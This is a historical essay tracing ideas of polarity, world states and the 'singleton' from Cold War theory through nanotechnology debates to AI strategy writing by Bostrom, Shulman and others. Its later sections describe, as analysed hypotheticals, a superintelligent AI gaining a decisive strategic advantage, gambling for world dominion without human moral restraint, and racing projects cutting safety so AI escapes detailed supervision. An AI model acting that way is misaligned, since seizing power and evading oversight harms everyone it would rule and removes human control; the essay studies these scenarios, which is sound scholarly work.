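Scholars still disagreed about the world's polarity in 2025 and 2026. Jennifer Lind had argued in *Back to Bipolarity* (2024) that China already met the standard set by past great powers, while Emma Ashford's *First Among Equals* (2025) described a world becoming multipolar. The American government had moved away from the language of primacy. In January 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called unipolarity an anomaly left by the end of the Cold War. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Chinese military spending rose from 8 per cent of American spending in 2000 to nearly a third in 2024. In writing on AI, "unipolar" can also describe a possible future, as when Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic,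 writes of a "unipolar world".

### Wendt's world state

All these scholars assumed that states would continue to live under anarchy, whatever the number of great powers. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued instead that anarchy will eventually end in a world state, which he defined as a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence.

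Wendt thought two forces lead to a world state. Military technology makes war more destructive, which gives states a reason to accept limits on their freedom to fight. People and groups also want others to recognise them as equals, an idea he took from the German philosopher Hegel. Those denied recognition will resist, and better weapons let them do more harm to the strong. Wendt described five stages, each unstable because it leaves someone without secure recognition.

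| Stage | What states accept | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | No limits on conquest | No state's existence is secure |
| Society of states | One another's sovereignty | War is still legitimate, and people die in it |
| World society | Peaceful settlement of disputes | No one has to help the victim of an aggressor |
| Collective security | A duty to defend any victim | A state can still withdraw |
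| World state | Binding common enforcement | Nothing that would drive further change, according to Wendt |

Such a state would not need a single world army or a president. Countries could keep their own governments, cultures and even armed forces, as long as a common authority could order a response to any threat and no country could leave. Wendt thought the European Union was not far from this on a regional scale. His world state would be close to a singleton, although its decisions could come from a looser set of common institutions than Bostrom's single agency. A world empire created by conquest might also be a singleton, but Wendt thought it would be unstable because its subjects would keep fighting for recognition.

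One objection is that great powers have little reason to give up their independence. Wendt answered that this will change as they suffer more for denying recognition to others. But if nuclear weapons make war among great powers as unlikely as Waltz believed, the strongest states can avoid destruction without a common authority, and the process could stop at the second or third stage. Nationalism is another obstacle, though Wendt argued that a world state could satisfy nations by recognising them, as federal states do.

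Vaughn Shannon raised a more basic objection in 2005. Wendt was known for arguing that anarchy has no fixed consequences, because states shape it through their ideas about one another. Shannon thought this was inconsistent with claiming that states must eventually form a world state whatever they choose. Wendt's defence was that people's choices affect how and how quickly this happens, but not whether it does. But his article shows at most that each stage creates pressure for change. It does not show that this pressure must always succeed, or rule out a catastrophic war that permanently prevents the last stage.

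### Deudney: when anarchy becomes unsafe

Daniel Deudney, another American political scientist, asked in *Bounding Power* (2007) under what material conditions people can be safe without a common authority. He did not claim that any outcome was inevitable, but argued that safety depends on what he called violence interdependence, or how easily people in different places can do each other serious harm. Separate governments can coexist in reasonable safety where distance, mountains or primitive weapons keep it low, but anarchy becomes intolerable where it is intense, as it would be for neighbours in a single town.

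The area that needs a common authority has therefore grown with technology. Gunpowder and better transport made many small European states indefensible, and larger ones absorbed them. Nuclear missiles, which can reach any country within about half an hour, made the problem global. Deudney called this conclusion "nuclear one worldism" and traced it to writers of the 1940s who believed independent states could no longer protect their people because of the bomb.

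Waltz concluded that fear of retaliation with the same weapons makes anarchy safer. The disagreement depends on how reliable deterrence is over a long period. If the annual chance of a nuclear war is 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one in a century is about 10 per cent; if it is 1 per cent, the chance rises to about 63 per cent. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is consistent with either figure.

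Deudney proposed that states replace anarchy by binding one another through arms control, which would reduce weapons, keep them off alert and divide authority over them. He opposed a powerful world government because a ruler with no outside rivals could become a despot. His model was the early United States, which he called the Philadelphian system. Its member states had a common government but kept their own militias, and no single body held all the power. That union avoided both anarchy and central domination for more than seventy years, then broke down in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people.

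## 1986–2006: Nanotechnology debates and the idea of a singleton

Deudney thought nuclear missiles had made anarchy unsafe. Outside political science, a group of engineers and futurists had worried since the 1980s that molecular nanotechnology, which nobody had built, might be even more dangerous. It would use molecule-sized machines to assemble products with atomic precision. Some of these machines, called replicating assemblers, could also copy themselves. People who asked what states would do with assemblers often reasoned from the Cold War, and Bostrom took part in their debates years before he wrote his note on the singleton.

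### Drexler's leading force

The American engineer Eric Drexler brought the idea to a wide public in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He expected a "leading force", probably an organisation controlled by one or more governments, to develop assemblers first. It would soon have to defend against dangerous replicators, which would be far simpler to design than systems that could stop them, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. He therefore expected a period of danger however well the leading force prepared.

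Drexler proposed several ways to gain time. Engineers could design replicators that stopped after a fixed number of copies or needed a "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. The public could have limited assemblers that would make houses and computers but no weapons. Researchers could work in sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, which would destroy their contents if anyone opened them. The leading force could also destroy the records of how it had made the first assemblers. But Drexler thought these measures would only delay the day when someone else built something dangerous.

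Drexler's lasting solution was the "active shield", an automated defence that would hunt dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt bacteria. If automated engineering systems worked a million times faster than human engineers, the leading force could do a million years of design work on its shields in one year. That estimate excludes testing time, and he also wanted to try the shields in Earthlike environments in space.

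If the leading force had no serious rivals, the shields would have to withstand only what people could build in secret, rather than the resources of half a continent. Drexler expected the leading force to gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage, and he thought it would probably use this to prevent opponents from catching up. This outcome is close to what Bostrom later called a singleton, but Drexler did not recommend conquest.

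He considered the alternatives with the Soviet Union in mind. A worldwide ban would fail, he argued, because inspectors could not find microscopic machines or AI software, and because no clear line separated either technology from ordinary biochemistry and computing. If the democracies ran a secret crash programme, Soviet leaders would learn of it and might attack while they still could. A balance of power had kept some measure of peace for four decades, when a country could be several years behind in technology and still defend itself. He warned that with replicators or advanced AI, "a lag of a single day could be fatal".

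Joint development with the Soviet Union might keep the two sides level, but Drexler pointed out that this would not make them safe. Two frightened gunmen with their weapons drawn are evenly matched, but the one who shoots first wins. The example closely resembles Schelling's householder and burglar.

Drexler therefore wanted the democracies to keep a lead large enough for them to proceed without panic. He also wanted them to offer the Soviet Union a part in the work and not to threaten any government's control of its own territory. But Soviet leaders would have had to trust countries that would soon be able to disarm them. Drexler hoped that open institutions with strong checks and balances might earn some of that trust. Waltz's later argument about unipolarity suggests that such institutions would not have earned enough, since weaker states can never be sure that a dominant one will keep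 behaving well.

The end of the Cold War removed the main opponent from this plan but not the danger of a race. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of a 1991 book that Drexler wrote with Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, describes a future in which the Soviet threat has faded and the alliances against it have weakened. Japan builds the first assembler and keeps the details secret, and Europe and the United States soon follow. No great power is especially hostile, but military planners in each find more and more ways for the leading power to disarm the rest safely. In a happier scenario, the industrial democracies share their research, jointly hold the decisive lead, and use export controls left over from the Cold War to keep the technology from dictators. The book attributes much of the allies' unity to their common fear of the Soviet Union, as Waltz did at the time.

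### Gubrud on factories that copy themselves

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, applied Cold War theory to the subject much more systematically in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper for a Foresight Institute conference. He argued partly against American military planners, who wanted to use better technology to stay ahead of any future "global peer competitor". He thought they had learned the wrong lesson from the quick victory over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had been outnumbered and a generation behind in technology, so the war did not show how the same weapons would perform against an equal.

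Gubrud took the concepts of arms-race stability and crisis stability from what he called "strategic stability theory, as developed during the Cold War". Nuclear competition had eventually become fairly stable in both senses, because neither side gained much by building more weapons or striking first. He argued that competition with self-replicating factories would not be stable in either sense.

The problem with the arms race is that exponential growth magnifies a small head start. Gubrud supposed that a mature assembler might copy itself in about fifteen minutes. A country that began its build-up one replication cycle late would have about half its rival's forces, and each further cycle of delay would halve its relative strength again. If forces double every *T* minutes and one side starts *D* minutes early, its forces will be 2^(*D*/*T*) times as large as its rival's. The table compares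 Gubrud's fifteen minutes with slower rates of growth.

| Head start | Doubling every 15 minutes | Doubling every day | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 | Almost equal |
| 1 hour | 16 to 1 | 1.03 to 1 | Almost equal |
| 1 day | As far ahead as resources allow | 2 to 1 | Almost equal |
| 1 week | As far ahead as resources allow | 128 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 |
| 1 year | As far ahead as resources allow | As far ahead as resources allow | 2 to 1 |

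A small difference in technology would matter almost as much as a head start. If both sides started together, but one side's assemblers took fifteen minutes to copy themselves and the other's took sixteen, the faster side would have four times as many after eight hours.

The growth must stop when the available matter and energy run out, and this makes the situation more dangerous. Suppose each side can expand its forces a billionfold, which takes about thirty doublings, or seven and a half hours at fifteen minutes per doubling. A side that starts an hour late is behind by sixteen to one until its rival runs out of materials, and draws level an hour after that. The leader therefore has an overwhelming advantage that it will soon lose. Copeland expected great powers to start wars in this position, though he was writing about decline over years.

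The strength of the argument depends on how quickly governments can respond. Gubrud acknowledged that early assemblers would be slower and need special facilities. At one doubling a day, an hour's delay would hardly matter, but President Kennedy took six days in October 1962 to choose and announce a response to the Soviet missiles in Cuba. A rival that doubled its forces every day for six days would be ahead by 64 to 1.

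Gubrud thought that crises would also become harder to survive. Vast numbers of tiny sensors would expose missile submarines, whose concealment had helped keep the Cold War stable. The two sides' machines would be mixed together throughout the oceans and in orbit, each within reach of an enemy. A side that attacked everywhere at once could destroy most of the other's machines before they responded. A laser beam travels between two devices ten metres apart in about 33 billionths of a second, while a warning to a headquarters 10,000 kilometres away takes at least a million times as long.

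The same technology could undermine nuclear deterrence. Machines could dig shelters for a whole population within days, build almost any number of interceptors, and slip into enemy territory to disable missiles. In terms of Wohlstetter's problem, the shelters would raise the number of warheads that must arrive to deter an attack, the interceptors would lower each warhead's chance of arriving, and the infiltrators would reduce the number left to launch. Nuclear powers could respond by building hundreds of thousands or even millions more warheads, which Gubrud thought might postpone the danger, but with terrible consequences.

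Gubrud also expected states to have less reason to stay on good terms. If every country could make what it needed from local materials, trade would shrink just as the oceans and space became worth fighting over. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005), an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Mike Treder also argued that self-sufficient countries would have less incentive to maintain good relations, and he judged a stable balance like that of the Cold War "not likely". Waltz, by contrast, had thought that the superpowers' lack of trade spared them commercial quarrels.

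### Artificial general intelligence

Gubrud argued that "artificial general intelligence" could produce much the same dangers even without assemblers. His paper used the phrase years before it became common. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in almost any industrial or military task. They would not need to be conscious or resemble people.

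In Gubrud's account, people limited the Cold War arms race more than materials did. Weapons engineers got tired and made mistakes, and soldiers and taxpayers resisted what their governments asked of them. If machines did all this work, a government could order a build-up or a war without delay or refusal. A fully automated industry could also reproduce itself by building more factories, although far more slowly than molecular assemblers would. The table's second and third columns may therefore be a better guide to such an industry than the first.

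Gubrud nevertheless doubted that any country would gain a decisive lead. Developing assemblers a few years before anyone else would be very expensive, and the companies and laboratories working towards them were spread over many countries. A country that succeeded would have at most a few years to decide whether to impose its will on the rest. Nuclear weapons would still deter it for much of that time, and he thought the leaders of a democracy would be reluctant to attack a large country that had not provoked them. He expected several states or blocs to acquire the technology.

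Gubrud's calculation that fifteen minutes can halve a country's relative strength applies to a race between countries that already have mature assemblers. The lead of a few years concerns the invention of assemblers, so the two figures do not conflict. He accepted that a country with a large enough lead could disarm all its rivals, perhaps with few casualties. He doubted that any country would get so far ahead and then act, but he thought that fear of such a lead would be enough to start a race.

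His solution was arms control, beginning with a ban on weapons in orbit while the great powers had little to fight about. Countries would have to let others monitor their territory to confirm that there was no mass build-up. In the long run he saw no alternative to an integrated security system, "in effect a single global regime", in which nations would keep their own laws and customs. Like Deudney ten years later, he feared that an ordinary world government might become a tyranny.

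### World dominion on the Extropians list

In August 1997 Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, raised the same problem on the Extropians list, an email forum for people interested in life extension, space settlement and machine intelligence. *Hanson antiproliferation method?* (Bostrom, 1997) began with the view, held by some people, that everyone has a right to own a nuclear bomb. If each bomb could kill a million people and one owner in a million used it, everyone would die. Nanotechnology might give many people comparable power, and Bostrom suggested a world government as one possible answer. Two days later Bostrom wrote that people should accept considerable inefficiency in such a government if it lowered the risk of annihilation.

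The discussion moved to "grey goo", runaway replicators that consume everything. Hal Finney predicted a band of war zones. Bostrom replied that this prediction assumed the first "nanopower" would not obtain world dominion, an assumption he found very dubious. Mark Grant (1997) answered with a parody in *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, imagining the same message on the Extropians list of 1937, with nuclear weapons in place of nanotechnology, and on the list of 1337, with gunpowder. He argued that people had often expected a new weapon to give its first owner control of the world, but that a balance of power had soon formed wherever several groups could develop it.

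Bostrom (1997) replied with two reasons why this time might be different. One group might already be strong enough to stop others from doing the research, as Grant had allowed. The stronger of two nanopowers could also eliminate the weaker and then easily repair its own damage. Bostrom added that he was not wishing for the outcome he predicted.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, attacked the historical parallels. Yudkowsky (1997) argued in the same thread that nanotechnology could subdue an enemy within days, whereas gunpowder could not, and that nuclear weapons could have done so, "but we didn't". Grant (1997) replied in a later message that the United States would still have had to invade with infantry. The evidence on the American nuclear monopoly favours Grant, since the Harmon committee of 1949 did not expect an atomic offensive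 to make the Soviet Union surrender.

The American nuclear monopoly is a poor test of Bostrom's prediction, because the United States never had the power he imagined for the first nanopower. By the Energy Department's figures, the American stockpile doubled every seven or eight months between 1945 and 1949, which gave the Soviet Union time to finish its own bomb. Grant's cases show that a balance can form when weapons spread faster than their first owner can exploit them, but not what happens when a build-up takes hours.

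Yudkowsky also thought that stability depended on the number of powers. If only three or four had nanotechnology, he thought, the world would be about as stable as it already was, depending on how likely a first strike was to succeed. If more than a hundred had it, "we'd be doomed". If each power independently had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of starting a catastrophic war, the chance of such a war over fifty years would be about 18 per cent with four powers, 59 per cent with the eighteen nuclear states that Waltz thought might someday exist, and more than 99 per cent with a hundred. Waltz would have rejected the assumption of a constant risk, since he believed that nuclear weapons made governments more careful. But his argument requires every government to be careful, which is harder to believe the more of them there are.

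Two other members of the list questioned the idea of a sudden victory. Feynman (1997), in *Goo prophylaxis*, agreed that an army fighting the most advanced nanotechnology would be like a bear fighting a helicopter gunship, but expected engineers to reach that technology through a series of stronger and stiffer materials. Each stage would take thousands of "genius-years", so nobody could develop it alone and in secret, and the world would have years of experience with weaker versions. Bostrom answered that replicators need not be perfect to reproduce. Forste (1997), in a reply to Yudkowsky, thought that imperfect designs would be very easy to counter.

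In September, Bostrom (1997) tried to list what the participants agreed on in *Goo prophylaxis: consensus*. One of his points was that, leaving ethics aside, a nanopower able to eliminate its competitors would gain more than it lost by doing so. McCluskey (1997) replied that this assumed the attacker could reliably predict the result, when a failed first strike might leave it facing powerful enemies with more reason to destroy it. Bostrom's earlier remark about repairing the damage does not meet this objection, because easy repairs would reduce the attacker's losses if it won but would not make a failed strike less dangerous.

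In a message on 5 September, Bostrom repeated the usual account that von Neumann and Russell had both favoured a pre-emptive strike during the American nuclear monopoly. He was unsure what would have been best, but noted that the strike had not happened. Grant replied that some Manhattan Project scientists had given information to the Soviet Union because they saw the danger of a world with only one nuclear power. So a state trying to keep a monopoly may face resistance from its own experts as well as its rivals.

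### The case for a singleton, and against it

In his 2005 note on the singleton, Bostrom returned in more general terms to the problems he had raised on the list. A single agency at the highest level might now arise without weapons. A human mind copied into a computer and enhanced to superintelligence might achieve world domination. Or a moral code might spread because its followers favoured one another. Once enough people had joined, outsiders would have a selfish reason to join too, as a growing customs union gives its neighbours a reason to apply. If the code was detailed enough to coordinate behaviour worldwide, Bostrom would count it as a singleton, even without a ruler.

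Besides ending arms races, a singleton could prevent a destructive race to colonise space. Here Bostrom relied on *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) by the economist Robin Hanson, who treated colonisation as natural selection. Colonists who use up local resources to send ships onward quickly reach the next star before those who stay to build something lasting. After many steps, the descendants of the hasty colonists dominate the frontier and leave little behind. This can happen even if nobody wants it, as long as each colony correctly fears that others will overtake it.

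A singleton could also change the course of evolution on Earth if competition began to favour ways of life that nobody valued. Bostrom's remaining argument was about inequality. A state, a small group or even one person might gain a decisive technological advantage and use it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. The winner might then form its own singleton. If people instead created a singleton earlier, and agreed on its rules before anyone knew who would be ahead, it could share the benefits more fairly.

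However, a bad singleton would be a disaster for a whole civilisation. When a single state adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, and foreign technology and the example of happier countries may encourage reform. North Korea's rulers, for example, have to guard against South Korean television programmes. A bad world state would face no outside pressure of this kind. Bostrom suggested that a good one might deliberately keep different societies within it. Trying to create a singleton by force could also be dangerous, as could trying to prevent one.

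Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. He was less certain than Wendt, who had argued two years earlier that a world state was inevitable, but his claim covered more kinds of outcome. His main evidence was the growth of social organisation from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city states, nation states and international bodies. He also expected better surveillance, lie detection and AI to make central control easier, although cryptography might make it harder. A catastrophic war could increase support for a common authority, as the world wars had led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

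The historical trend is less clear than this suggests. International organisations multiplied in the twentieth century, but none could overrule a great power on a matter of war. Empires broke up over the same period, and United Nations membership rose from 51 states in 1945 to 191 in 2005. The word "eventually" also makes the hypothesis almost impossible to refute, because a world that stayed divided for ten thousand years could still unite later.

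Bostrom thought a singleton might last forever if surveillance and mind control could prevent any challenge from within. Waltz expected other states to restore a balance of power eventually, but a singleton with complete control would leave no other states to do so, so its downfall would have to come from its own subjects or mistakes.

### What the references show

Bostrom's note cites his own paper on human evolution, Drexler on the possibility that one agency gains a decisive lead, Gubrud on the dangers of arms races, Hanson on the race into space, and Robert Wright's *Nonzero* (1999) on the long growth of social organisation. It does not cite Wendt or any neorealist.

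Bostrom's references to Drexler and Gubrud are good evidence that Cold War reasoning reached him through the debate on nanotechnology. Drexler wrote about how the Soviet Union would react to an American breakthrough, and Gubrud openly used Cold War stability theory. Bostrom drew on them selectively, citing Gubrud on arms races but not discussing Gubrud's doubts that anyone would gain a decisive lead.

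There is no similar evidence that Bostrom drew on polarity theory. He was already using the word "multipolar" in September 1997, when he wrote that in a multipolar world one "immune system" or another would have to protect the whole Earth from hostile replicators, but he meant only that there was more than one power. He may have read the neorealists without citing them, since a seven-page note cannot cite everything its author has read, but he did not engage with their main disagreements, such as whether states balance against a leader or give up once it is strong enough.

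### From assemblers to AI

By 2006 nobody had built an assembler, and the strategic setting had changed. Drexler (2006) noted in *Engines of Creation 2.0* that the Soviet Union had fallen and the United States was the unchallenged military power. The American government was spending billions of dollars on nanotechnology, but its programme mostly concerned fine particles, coatings and similar products, and according to Drexler its organisers avoided molecular manufacturing altogether. Congress asked a National Research Council committee to review the programme, and the committee concluded that the performance of molecular manufacturing systems could be calculated in theory but "not predicted with confidence".

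Drexler had also abandoned the tiny self-replicating machines of his first book, because desktop-sized factories would be simpler and more efficient. This made an accident with runaway replicators less likely, but it did not remove the risk of the arms race Gubrud described. Drexler expected a ten-kilogram factory to make ten kilograms of products in a few hours or less. If a factory could build a copy of itself in three hours, and each copy could do the same, one factory could become a million in two and a half days.

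AI gradually replaced nanotechnology in these arguments. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) listed superhuman AI among the things that advanced nanotechnology would make possible. The 2005 note treated a breakthrough in either field as a way for one agency to gain a decisive lead. By the time of *Superintelligence* (2014), AI was the central case.

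## 2008–2014: One superintelligence or many in early AI strategy writing

Drexler and Gubrud had written mostly about governments that would own factories and weapons. Once AI became the central case, writers began to speak of "projects", which might belong to a government, a company or a few programmers. In their scenarios, the software itself grew more capable. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, whom Bostrom quotes. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a still better machine. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

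Software changed the problem in two opposing ways. A self-improving program might let one small group outgrow everyone else before anyone noticed. But software is also easy to copy, so rivals might catch up within days.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on takeoff

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this at length on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky expected a "local" takeoff, in which one AI would improve its own design, use the better design to find further improvements, and go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks or even hours. The rest of the world would have no time to respond, so there would be one power. Fairly small changes to an ape's brain had made humans the dominant species, and he thought a few insights into how to build a mind might have a similarly large effect.

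Hanson also expected very fast growth, but across a whole economy. By Hanson's estimates, the world economy doubled about every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years under industry. Bostrom notes that another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Hanson thought the most likely cause of such a jump was emulations, working copies of human brains on computers. Hanson expected many firms to make, improve and trade the parts of this technology, with none able to do everything better than all the others combined, so there would be many powers.

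They disagreed mainly about whether progress in AI comes from a few large insights or many small ones. Hanson had been an AI researcher for nine years and, in a passage that Grace quotes, could not recall an architecture choice that made "a huge difference, relative to other reasonable architecture choices". He thought getting many details right mattered more. A single project can keep one great insight secret, but details accumulate fastest when thousands of people work on them and sell each other the results.

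Hanson's view also has a difficulty, because fast growth makes it harder for several powers to stay level. If an economy doubles every two weeks, a country that starts two months late will begin with an economy about one-twentieth the size of the leader's. For many powers to survive, the technology would have to spread within weeks, whereas industry took decades to spread from Britain to Germany and Japan.

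Later AI research has supported Hanson's view of how systems improve. The blog post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that Yudkowsky was at first sceptical of deep learning, the method behind today's language models, and thought explicit programming more promising. Language models need long training runs, so the post predicts a takeoff lasting months or years, with several projects improving at once. A later kind of AI could still improve itself without such training.

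### Shulman on arms races and arms control

Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, asked how states would behave if they expected an intelligence explosion. In a 2011 extended abstract, Shulman and Stuart Armstrong, who later worked with Bostrom at Oxford, compared a race between states to reach one with the race for nuclear weapons.

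They thought the main danger was that AI would speed up all military research. Drones and other automated weapons worried them less, since a country that lagged slightly in those could still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But a government with a few months of sole access to such an AI system might go through many generations of technology before its rivals got through one. That would give it a much better chance of safely disarming a nuclear power than a lead of one generation would. Leads of that length have been common. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and Britain had taken part in it.

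An AI race would also be dangerous before anyone used the resulting AI as a weapon. An accident could kill everyone, while most of the benefits of success would go to the winner, so each competitor would have a reason to accept more risk than was good for the world. For example, a competitor could give its AI more computing power so that it worked faster, but people could then no longer supervise it in detail. The governments most optimistic about the risks would tend to take the lead.

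States would therefore gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but Shulman and Armstrong expected agreement to be harder to reach. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and large equipment that inspectors could look for, but an AI project needed only skilled researchers and computers, which could be almost anywhere. A government that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might also soon be too strong to punish.

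Shulman and Armstrong suggested that early AI systems might help solve this problem. If these systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could enforce safety rules on everyone else and develop later systems slowly. But this relies on the winners of a hurried race having been careful enough to avoid a catastrophe.

Inspection now looks like a less severe problem than it did in 2011, because the most advanced AI depends on large data centres. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes the development of such AI as quite vulnerable to physical attack and sabotage, and inspectors could find many of the buildings that an enemy could bomb.

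Others doubted that governments would want an agreement. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, expected governments to take over the leading AI projects, or at least work closely with them, unless a takeoff surprised everyone or the developers stayed hidden. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point. They agreed that the American military would not try to prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Tomasik also cites a 1986 study by Ted Greenwood, who found that no arms-control agreement had stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and could build.

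### A race in which the winner may destroy everyone

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned the argument about accidents into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*, published as a report in 2013 and in a journal in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model as a game in which each of *n* players chooses a level of safety once.

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0, which makes disaster certain if that team wins, and 1, which makes it impossible. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If there is no disaster, the outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the teams' "enmity". At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

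Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both teams know these figures, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its speed is 0. The other team can then win with a safety level just under 0.5, which is worth almost 0.5 to it. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so the other team will race. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.6, where the other team gets 0.3 whether it races or not. The leader then wins, but with a 40 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity rises to 1 here, the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent.

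The table gives the average chance of disaster at an enmity of 0.5, if every capability between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every column, because the leaders are closer together and a careful team is less likely to win. The race is also more dangerous when teams know something about capabilities than when they know nothing. Teams that know they are close have a strong reason to cut safety, since a small cut may decide the race. But at this level of enmity, the danger is greater when each team knows only its own capability than when it knows everyone's, because a team that is far ahead does not know that it can be careful and still win.

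Waltz also thought that more competitors meant more danger, but he blamed misjudgement. In the race model, teams may cause a disaster even though they know one another's strength exactly and make no mistakes. But the model cannot show whether the future will have one power or many, because it assumes that the first team to finish takes the prize.

Later models changed some of these assumptions. *To regulate or not* (2019) found that a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins the race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a two-company game in which unsafe development brings 1.5 units of progress per round instead of 1, but the resulting risk falls only on the winner, which mainly stands to lose its own prize. In the 2013 model, an unsafe team risks everyone's future. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*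 (2026) tested human players and found that falling behind drove them toward unsafe development.

### When a lead becomes decisive

Chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, considers whether one project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a question the race model had left out. The answer depends on how long the lead is compared with the takeoff. If an AI goes from human level to far beyond it in hours, days or weeks, the first project will probably finish its takeoff before the second begins. If the takeoff lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and probably none will be far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

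To judge how long a lead might be, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union had competed over. The follower was about 49 months behind with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. If an AI takeoff lasted two weeks, any of these leads would let the first project finish before the second started. If it lasted a year, only three would, and if it lasted ten years, none would.

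Two projects can be in takeoff at the same time and still end up far apart in capability. In Bostrom's example, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the "crossover", the point at which it contributes more to its own improvement than all outside researchers do. It takes three more months to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead reaches that level in month 12, when its rival is still three months short of the crossover.

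The gap between the leading project and its rival widens because growth speeds up. Bostrom writes the rate of improvement as d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*, where *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the effort and skill that go into improving it, and *R* is how hard it is to improve. In one illustration, outside researchers double the system's ability every 18 months, and after the crossover the AI adds its own work, which increases with its ability. With steady doubling alone, a project with a one-month lead would stay 4 per cent ahead. With the AI's work added, it is 4 per cent ahead at the crossover, 19 per cent ahead a year later, twice as capable as its rival after 17 months and eleven times as capable after 17.9 months.

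The formula would give infinite intelligence after 18 months, so physical limits must slow the growth before then. Once growth slowed, the follower would begin to catch up, as in Gubrud's arms race, and the leader would have a large advantage only briefly.

Bostrom also considered what might close the gap earlier. Rivals can copy or steal ideas, and a government can tax the leader or break it up. But a follower that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's work well enough to benefit from it. If hundreds of equally good projects were competing, the first two would probably finish close together, but Bostrom expected only a handful of serious competitors.

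Bostrom thought a very small group could win the race to superintelligence, since a few people, or even one, could supply the last missing idea if earlier research was public. But the people who build a system may not control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but it answered to the American government, which in turn answered to an electorate of about a tenth of the world's adults. Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project they thought was close to a takeoff, if they noticed it in time.

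### Why a winner might not stop where the United States did

A project with a decisive strategic advantage would still have to decide whether to use it. Bostrom compares this choice with the one the United States faced during its nuclear monopoly, when it perhaps had a decisive military lead or could have built one. The United States did not create a singleton, but Bostrom gives several reasons why an AI in a similar position might.

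One difference between governments and an AI may be how much they value additional resources. Few governments would risk all their territory for a 10 per cent chance of having ten times as much. The average result is the same, but the extra territory is worth less to them than what they already have. If the value of territory grew with the square root of its area, the gamble would be worth only about a third as much as keeping what they had. An AI might value every additional unit of resources equally. A chance slightly above 10 per cent would then be enough to make it gamble.

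People also follow moral rules, act out social roles and hesitate to do something irreversible when they cannot foresee the result. An AI might have no such rules and might predict the result much better. Human conspirators also have to fear one another, whereas a single AI would have no co-conspirators to fear.

The other restraint was that an atomic war in the late 1940s would have killed millions of people. Bostrom asks what a country would do if it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, or persuade their populations to accept a world government. He is not sure there would even be a good moral objection if the aim was to replace arms races with a fair and representative government.

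The American case is weaker evidence about restraint than this comparison suggests, because the United States had a small arsenal and may never have had a decisive advantage to give up. Truman's reluctance to use the bomb shows that a leader can refuse a terrible and uncertain war, but not what he would have done with Bostrom's button. We can therefore learn little from the early nuclear age about whether a human government with a decisive lead would hold back, and even less about whether an AI would.

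### A small project in a large economy

Many readers doubted that any project would get that far ahead. Grace's summary of the chapter includes a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. In his view, a small group with a technical lead does less research than everyone else combined, so larger groups overtake it. The small group usually sells its technology before then, because the technology is more useful on a larger scale.

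Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. It would then do the work of a ten-trillion-dollar organisation, about a sixth of the world output that Bostrom assumes elsewhere in the book. Christiano thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

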